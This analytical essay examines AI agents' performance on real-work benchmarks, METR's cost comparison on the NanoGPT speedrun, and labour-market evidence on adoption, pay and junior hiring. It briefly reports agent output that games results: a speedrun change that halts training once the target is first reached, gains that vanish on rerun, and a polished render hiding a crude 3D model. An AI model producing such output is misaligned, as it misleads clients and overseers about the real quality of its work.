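The kind of output probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that evaluators could inspect on a web page, so their test has many drawings, videos and three-dimensional models, while GDPval mostly requires research and writing. The agents' few early successes included reports, data visualisations, logos and sound effects. AI also did poorly on a third test, APEX-Agents, which sets tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours. According to Brand and Burnham, the best AI scored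 only 30% in February 2026. The tasks are much shorter than GDPval's, but the AI has to find the right documents among many irrelevant ones, and the test's makers adjusted the tasks to be hard for AI.

Limited tools also held back some of the agents. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents on the Remote Labor Index had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts the way a demanding client would. Since better models and better tools arrived together, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% doesn't show how much each contributed.

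The difference in the unit of work probably explains part of the gap between the two tests, and the difference in the kind of output probably explains more, but we can't calculate either share from these results. A more direct test would score each freelance project both as a whole and part by part, and would include text-only projects.

Such projects are hard to score. For the bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the model to notice the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older AI models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. A client who hopes to repair an AI's weak steps can easily miss a fault like the one in the bathroom model.

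Neither test covers a whole job. Both provide the necessary information at the start, so the AI never has to ask a client what they meant. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with people. Brand and Burnham think very high scores would change professional jobs without ending them, because people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* makes a similar point about professors, who teach, do research, support students and fill in annual reports. An AI that takes over one of these tasks changes how a professor spends the week.

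A test by the research organisation Epoch AI came closer to ordinary employment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The result reflects one employer's standards, but it is recent and covers the strongest public models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of general AI ability.

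### What experienced workers would accept

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, covers far more occupations than either test but uses smaller tasks. It started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out the 63% of tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks that contained all the necessary information.

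The researchers had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer the examples in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how they thought a manager would see them. Nobody told the raters that AI had written the answers. The results cover more than 60,000 ratings of 12,078 examples.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers that reached it |
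|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | At least "minimally sufficient": usable without edits | 60% |
| 8 or more | At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

The headline figure of 60% uses the lowest of these standards, which only requires an answer to do what the task asks for. The Remote Labor Index requires an AI to do at least as well as the professional originally hired for the job. Even the highest rating only means that an answer is better than an average worker's, which is far from superhuman. But the 60% includes many weak and outdated models. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

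AI's success rate was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and lowest in law, at just under 50%. Mertens and colleagues had removed the tasks that a language model can't help with, such as purely physical ones, so the 69% describes how well AI handles the written part of a repairer's work, not how much of the whole job it could do. Even if AI did most of a repair firm's paperwork, the firm could still need all its repairers.

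The study also allows a rough test of the arithmetic about steps. The fitted curve for "minimally sufficient" work gives a success rate of about 68% for tasks that take a person ten minutes and 62% for those that take 100 minutes. If a 100-minute task were a chain of ten independent ten-minute tasks, the success rate would fall to 2%. Success therefore fell far less with length than the simple calculation predicts. In METR's data, which come mainly from software tasks, success falls about four times as steeply with length on the same scale.

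Mertens and colleagues suggest that the steepness depends on how many more steps have to succeed in sequence as tasks get longer. One wrong line can break a whole program, but a report with one dull paragraph may still be acceptable. Another possible reason is that the test removed much of the work that makes tasks long. A person who spends two days on a task whose answer fits in 600 words may spend most of that time gathering information, which the request here already contained. An AI that can write the final page is useful, but the study doesn't show that it could have done the two days of work.

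Mertens and colleagues estimate that, if recent progress continues, the best models will produce minimally sufficient work on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario, though the newest model they tested is already more than a year old. If a job consisted of ten such tasks and failures were independent, models with those success rates would complete between 28% and 74% of jobs without help, compared with about 3% at a success rate of 70%. If a person redid the failed tasks, the change would look more gradual, because the share they had to redo would fall from three in ten to somewhere between one in eight and one in thirty-three.

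### Adding up unlike tasks

Gregory Lewis, a physician and researcher, argues that no neutral scale exists for averaging all these scores into one measure of how much human work AI can do. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but a rise of one point on a test isn't always the same amount of improvement. Test scores are decent evidence of who is better at maths but not of how much better. Someone who gets six answers out of ten isn't 50% better than someone who gets four.

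If scores only rank results, anyone can widen or narrow the gaps between them without contradicting the evidence, and the averages depend on the gaps chosen. An example with two invented AIs that each do two kinds of work illustrates this.

| | Reports accepted | Invoices checked correctly | Average score | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 50% | 99% | 74.5% | 2.30 |
| Second AI | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 1.24 |

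The second AI has the higher average score, but the first is well ahead on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that many statistical models use and that gives much more weight to improvements near 100%. Both calculations are correct. A company that checks a million invoices a year would probably care about an error rate of 1% instead of 20%, while a company that mostly writes reports would choose the second AI.

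Lewis makes the same objection to more sophisticated measures, including time horizons. Ratings like those used in chess give the odds of winning, but a program that outscores another at coding 99.9% of the time isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding. Indexes that combine many tests have to assume a curve relating ability to score, and that curve determines how large each improvement looks. People also tend to design new tests to separate the best current models, so an index partly reflects their choices.

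The best reply is that a buyer can count money and accepted projects without needing a scale of ability. Mazeika and colleagues report the value of the projects each AI completes, based on what people charged for them. They also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of a fixed set of projects falls when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable option for each one.

Suppose people charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects. An AI can do the first for $20 and the second for $250, but can't do the third. It completes 67% of the projects, which are worth 30% of the total. But the buyer saves money only on the first, so the total cost falls by just 8%, from $1,000 to $920. These percentages measure different things, and none of them depends on how a scale is stretched. On the actual index, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, which made up only 1.2% of the total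 value.

This reply doesn't make the measure neutral, because the result still depends on which 240 projects were chosen and on the past prices used to weight them. If the set contained more reports and fewer animations, the AI's share would probably rise even if the AI hadn't improved. But the weights are public, and a buyer with different needs can replace them. Lewis's argument is therefore stronger against a claim that AI has reached some percentage of human ability than against a claim that it can do some percentage of a stated set of jobs. It is weakest against the claim that an AI is superhuman at a single task, which requires only a ranking.

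## Does being cheaper than people predict replacement?

American employers advertised for more programmers in October 2026 than in the spring of 2025, even though AI now costs far less than a person on many programming tasks. Most of the growth was in jobs for experienced people. This is evidence against treating relative cost as the best guide to replacement. If it were, people should be losing work wherever AI is cheaper.

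### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) has proposed a way to measure where an AI stops being the cheaper choice. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement for the same money. With less to spend, a buyer does better with the agent, and with more to spend, a buyer does better with the person. The measure suits problems with a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, and takes four steps:

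1. Choose a problem and a starting point, preferably one that people have already worked on hard.
2. Let the agent work, and record how much it has improved the score at each level of spending, including the cost of its experiments.
3. Estimate how much improvement the same money buys from people.
4. Find the budget at which the two curves cross.

The curves cross because agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then run out, while people keep finding more at a steadier rate. Suppose a person delivers a 1% improvement for every $2,500. An agent finds 1% with its first $500, but only another 0.2% with the next $2,500. After $3,000 either would have delivered 1.2%, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. A sensible buyer would switch to the person after the first $500, because each further dollar buys five times as much improvement from the person. By then the agent has saved the buyer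 $2,000. METR thinks this saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds it harder to estimate.

If an agent never fell behind, the curves would never cross and the agent would have no horizon. METR notes that if this were true of AI research as a whole, many definitions would count that research as automated.

METR first tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Two of the most active contributors told METR that six of their improvements, which together saved 9.8%, took them about 142 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every step, then raised the model's estimates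 because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version from March 2026 that trained in about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. The project's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One of the rejected changes stopped training as soon as the model being trained first reached the target, which might not work reliably in another run.

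The horizons also depend heavily on what human work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost tenfold makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. METR says its $2,500 estimate of that cost is very uncertain and probably too low, since it leaves out both the time contributors spent discussing ideas and the research they borrowed from others. If so, the true horizons are longer.

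Other features of the test could push the result either way. The starting version already included some AI-made improvements, which left fewer for the next AI to find. The models' developers may have trained them on this problem, which would make the result overstate their ability on new ones. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used them wastefully, though it doubts that a cheaper setup would have changed the horizons much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

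People had put about $250,000 worth of time into the speedrun, so METR concluded that agents working alone had made little difference to it. But in November, METR reported a large effect on AI research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

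The two results are compatible. Anthropic has stronger models than the ones METR tested on the speedrun, and its researchers work alongside them. The expenditure horizon compares an agent alone with a person alone, so it doesn't measure what they can do together. METR had warned that a person with an agent might do much better than either alone. So an AI can have a large effect on a field in which people are still better value for most of the work.

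### When AI is already far cheaper

On single programming tasks the difference in price is much larger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at their time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher, had raised the possibility that the cost of such tasks would grow faster than their length, for example by more than tripling in a year when the length tripled. Agents would then become less competitive with people even as their horizons grew. Redwood's figures suggest that this hasn't happened, since the percentage hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer.

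Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, and an AI attempt costs $3 and succeeds half the time. The AI is still cheaper as long as checking each attempt costs less than $47. AI is probably already cheaper for many programming tasks, because automatic tests do part of the checking.

OpenAI says that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of a person's time. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but it is still spending heavily on AI for researchers it continues to employ and describes as central to the research.

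### Which workers use AI

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. By May, 45% of workers used generative AI at work. The tasks AI most often helped with included reading documents for technical information (61% of the people who do this task), preparing research reports (61%) and designing computer systems (60%).

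Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%. They also compared actual use with predictions based on scores of how much language models could speed up each occupation's tasks.

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
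| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |

The best set of scores explained 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations, so capability only partly predicts use. Price explains some of the rest. A chatbot costs a receptionist and a chief executive about the same, but an hour of the executive's time is worth more, so the executive gains more from saving it. But price can't explain why special education teachers use AI more than twice as much as customer service representatives.

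Much of the variation in AI use is between people who do the same work and could use the same AI for the same price. The task alone explained only 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, while the task and the worker together explained 44%. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users in similar jobs, so some of the difference may come from practice. Neither a test score nor a calculation of cost parity would show these differences between workers.

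The survey also helps explain why cheap AI writing needn't put many writers out of work. In OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT, more than 15% of conversations fell under editing written material, but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations that officially list it as a task. Most editing is part of other work, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. AI could take over a large share of office writing without replacing any professional writers, because most people who write at work have other jobs.

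### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) could test whether using AI changes what people earn, because it linked survey answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be most useful, including software developers, journalists and marketing professionals.

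Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on workers' pay or hours, and their data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement did earn about 9% more than similar people who didn't use them, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out, so the study compared how the two groups' earnings changed afterwards.

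Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks in their jobs. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output. So a chatbot that saves an hour of drafting is a cheap substitute for that hour of work, but not for the employee. Users were also somewhat more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. But people often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

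These records end two years after ChatGPT's release, before coding agents became common. They are strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which many people had also expected to affect pay.

### Junior and senior programmers

American payroll records show a clearer effect, but only on the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, to study occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI could do or speed up. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Employers mostly adjusted by employing fewer young workers rather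 than by cutting their pay.

Kishan (2026) reports in *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* that the gap had grown to 19% by August 2026. UA.News (2026) reports in *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI* that the fall for young software developers was about 20%.

AI isn't the only possible cause. Technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic and cut back from 2022, when American interest rates also rose steeply and made investment more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole firm, so higher interest rates would not produce their result if they reduced hiring equally across a company. The result also held when they left out technology firms, so those firms don't explain it. But a company that is short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first, because they take longest to repay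 the cost of training them, and controlling for the firm doesn't rule that out.

Danish data up to 2024 suggest that AI was not the main cause of the decline in early-career jobs. These jobs also declined in Denmark in several exposed occupations, including software development and marketing, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Even under the assumptions that attribute the most to AI, its adoption could account for only about 0.14 points of that. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which the workplace comparison would miss.

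A newer study does connect the change to companies that use AI. Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink analysed 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements from 41 countries, up to March 2026. Kishan reports that senior employment at companies adopting AI rose by 6.7% over five years, while junior employment fell by 3%. Total employment at these companies grew faster than at others. Successful companies may be more likely to adopt AI, which could explain the growth, but success alone less clearly explains why they would employ fewer juniors. The result from Denmark could differ because AI has improved, because the studies cover different countries, or because they identify firms that use AI in different ways.

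Averages across all ages do not show this split. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job advertisements in exposed occupations as AI spread. American workers nevertheless thought, on average, that they had a 20% chance of losing their jobs to AI within two years. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that occupations where AI is most useful gained jobs and pay overall between 2019 and 2024, although AI could do little of their work for most of that period.

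Overall demand for programmers has partly recovered. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) notes that software developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. Indeed's index of software job advertisements fell from 233.8 at its 2022 peak to 61.1 in May 2025, then rose to 78.1 by October 2026, according to *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (IBTimes Australia, 2026). Much of the fall therefore came before programmers had capable coding agents, and the recovery came after Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. UA.News reports that senior jobs accounted for 71% of the growth in advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026.

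Advertised pay shows a similar pattern. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) reports an Indeed analysis that found jobs exposed to AI had gained a 5.7% pay premium since ChatGPT's release, after adjusting for changes in the mix of occupations. The premium fell to 2.4% after adjusting for seniority, job title by job title. The gain was largest for senior roles and much smaller for entry-level ones.

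All this fits the view that AI competes mainly with juniors, who often get small, well-specified tasks, and makes seniors more useful because they know what to ask for and can judge the result. If so, "cheaper than a programmer" could be true of juniors but not of seniors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes a similar distinction in its projections to 2035. It expects employment of "computer programmers", who write code to a specification, to fall by 7%, and employment of "software developers", who design systems, to grow by 10%.

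How many programming jobs survive also depends on how much more software people buy when it becomes cheaper. If AI cut the labour in each project by 40%, buyers would have to order 67% more projects to keep the same number of programmers employed. A cost parity calculation doesn't measure how much demand would grow.

Employers' own explanations for job cuts are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. IBTimes Australia reports that employers cited AI for 121,401 planned job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, but the monthly figure fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. A decline in AI's abilities is unlikely to explain that drop. A company that hired too many people may also prefer to blame AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm collects the figures, says that even where AI isn't doing the work, companies are spending the money for those roles on AI. If so, people can lose their jobs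 because of AI before it can do their work as cheaply as they do.

There is less evidence about writers. The Danish study found no significant effect on the pay or employment of journalists or marketing professionals, but its estimates for single occupations are imprecise. Payroll records also leave out freelancers, who are probably the writers most at risk. A company can stop ordering articles from a freelancer without announcing a layoff.

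### Why a cheap system may go unused

One reason not to use a cheap and capable AI is that its price leaves out the work of checking its output and explaining the context. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished and still contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks, and the goal may change as people work on them. Somebody has to explain all that to the AI, while a colleague who was at last week's meeting already knows it.

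Liability and privacy may explain some of the largest gaps that Bick and colleagues found between predicted and actual AI use. Of the people who prescribe medical treatments or devices, 5% used AI for it, though the prediction was 26%. For checking documents for accuracy or compliance, actual use was 8% and the prediction was 28%. A clinic that uses AI to prescribe is still responsible for the prescription, so it must pay for a careful review or risk a lawsuit.

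A buyer may also distrust a system that has become reliable. *AI can do the work* discusses a Claude model that had completed some tasks of about 16 hours, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that such a record won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. This seems right, because a company can't tell from a good average how bad the worst failure would be. It might be more persuaded if the system's failures in its own offices had cost little and done no harm.

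Staff can object too. Meta planned to reorganise around smaller teams supported by AI, but scaled back parts of the plan after resistance from employees and concerns about productivity, reliability and security, according to Business Today.

Finally, some buyers want a human author. A couple who hire a friend to write a wedding speech don't want a better speech from a stranger, and a newspaper that sells a columnist's opinions can't replace the columnist with an AI that has none of its own. For these buyers, cheaper AI text is a different product. It's unclear how common such buyers are, because readers who said they preferred a human-written story mostly paid the same for one they thought AI had written.

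### Why a mediocre system may be popular

An AI can also spread widely while it is worse than any professional, because often nobody would have hired a professional anyway. A plumber who asks a chatbot to improve an email to a customer wasn't going to pay a copywriter, so no copywriter loses work. The chatbot only has to be better than the plumber's own draft, or quicker. The plumber also knows what the email should say and can check it in seconds.

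Mistakes may also matter little. A list of twenty possible headlines is useful if one of them is good. A program that sorts someone's holiday photos can fail without much harm, and the owner can try again.

A manager can raise AI use within a week by telling everybody to use it, even if the AI gets no better or cheaper. In the Danish survey, about 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work, and the rate was nearly double where employers did promote them.

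Adoption is therefore a poor test of whether AI can compete with people. By that standard, AI would be much better suited to special education than to customer service, and an AI that everybody used for emails would rank above one that a few laboratories used to design drugs. Adoption figures are still useful for finding costs that a cost-parity calculation has left out. If an AI seems to cost a tenth as much as a person but hardly anyone buys it, the first thing to check is whether the calculation missed a cost.

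### If AI prices rise or fall

AI companies may sell below cost to win customers, in which case cost parity could disappear when the subsidy ends. This matters less when the AI's price is a small part of the total cost. In the earlier example, a person charges $100, while an AI costs $3 an attempt and succeeds half the time. If checking each attempt costs $20, each accepted result from the AI costs $46. The AI's price would have to rise tenfold before the person was as cheap, and halving it would save only $3 per accepted result.

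Prices matter more where agents run for days with little checking, or where one researcher uses thousands of dollars' worth of AI in a day. These buyers might cut back quickly if a subsidy ended. METR's speedrun is a partial exception, because most of the money went on computing for experiments, and a discount on the model alone would barely have changed the total.

Managers who think today's AI prices may not last also have a reason to use AI without replacing anyone. A company can cancel a subscription at the end of the month, but it can't easily rehire an experienced programmer or a writer who knows its customers. Not hiring a junior is easier to reverse than dismissing a senior, which may be another reason young workers have been the first to lose out.
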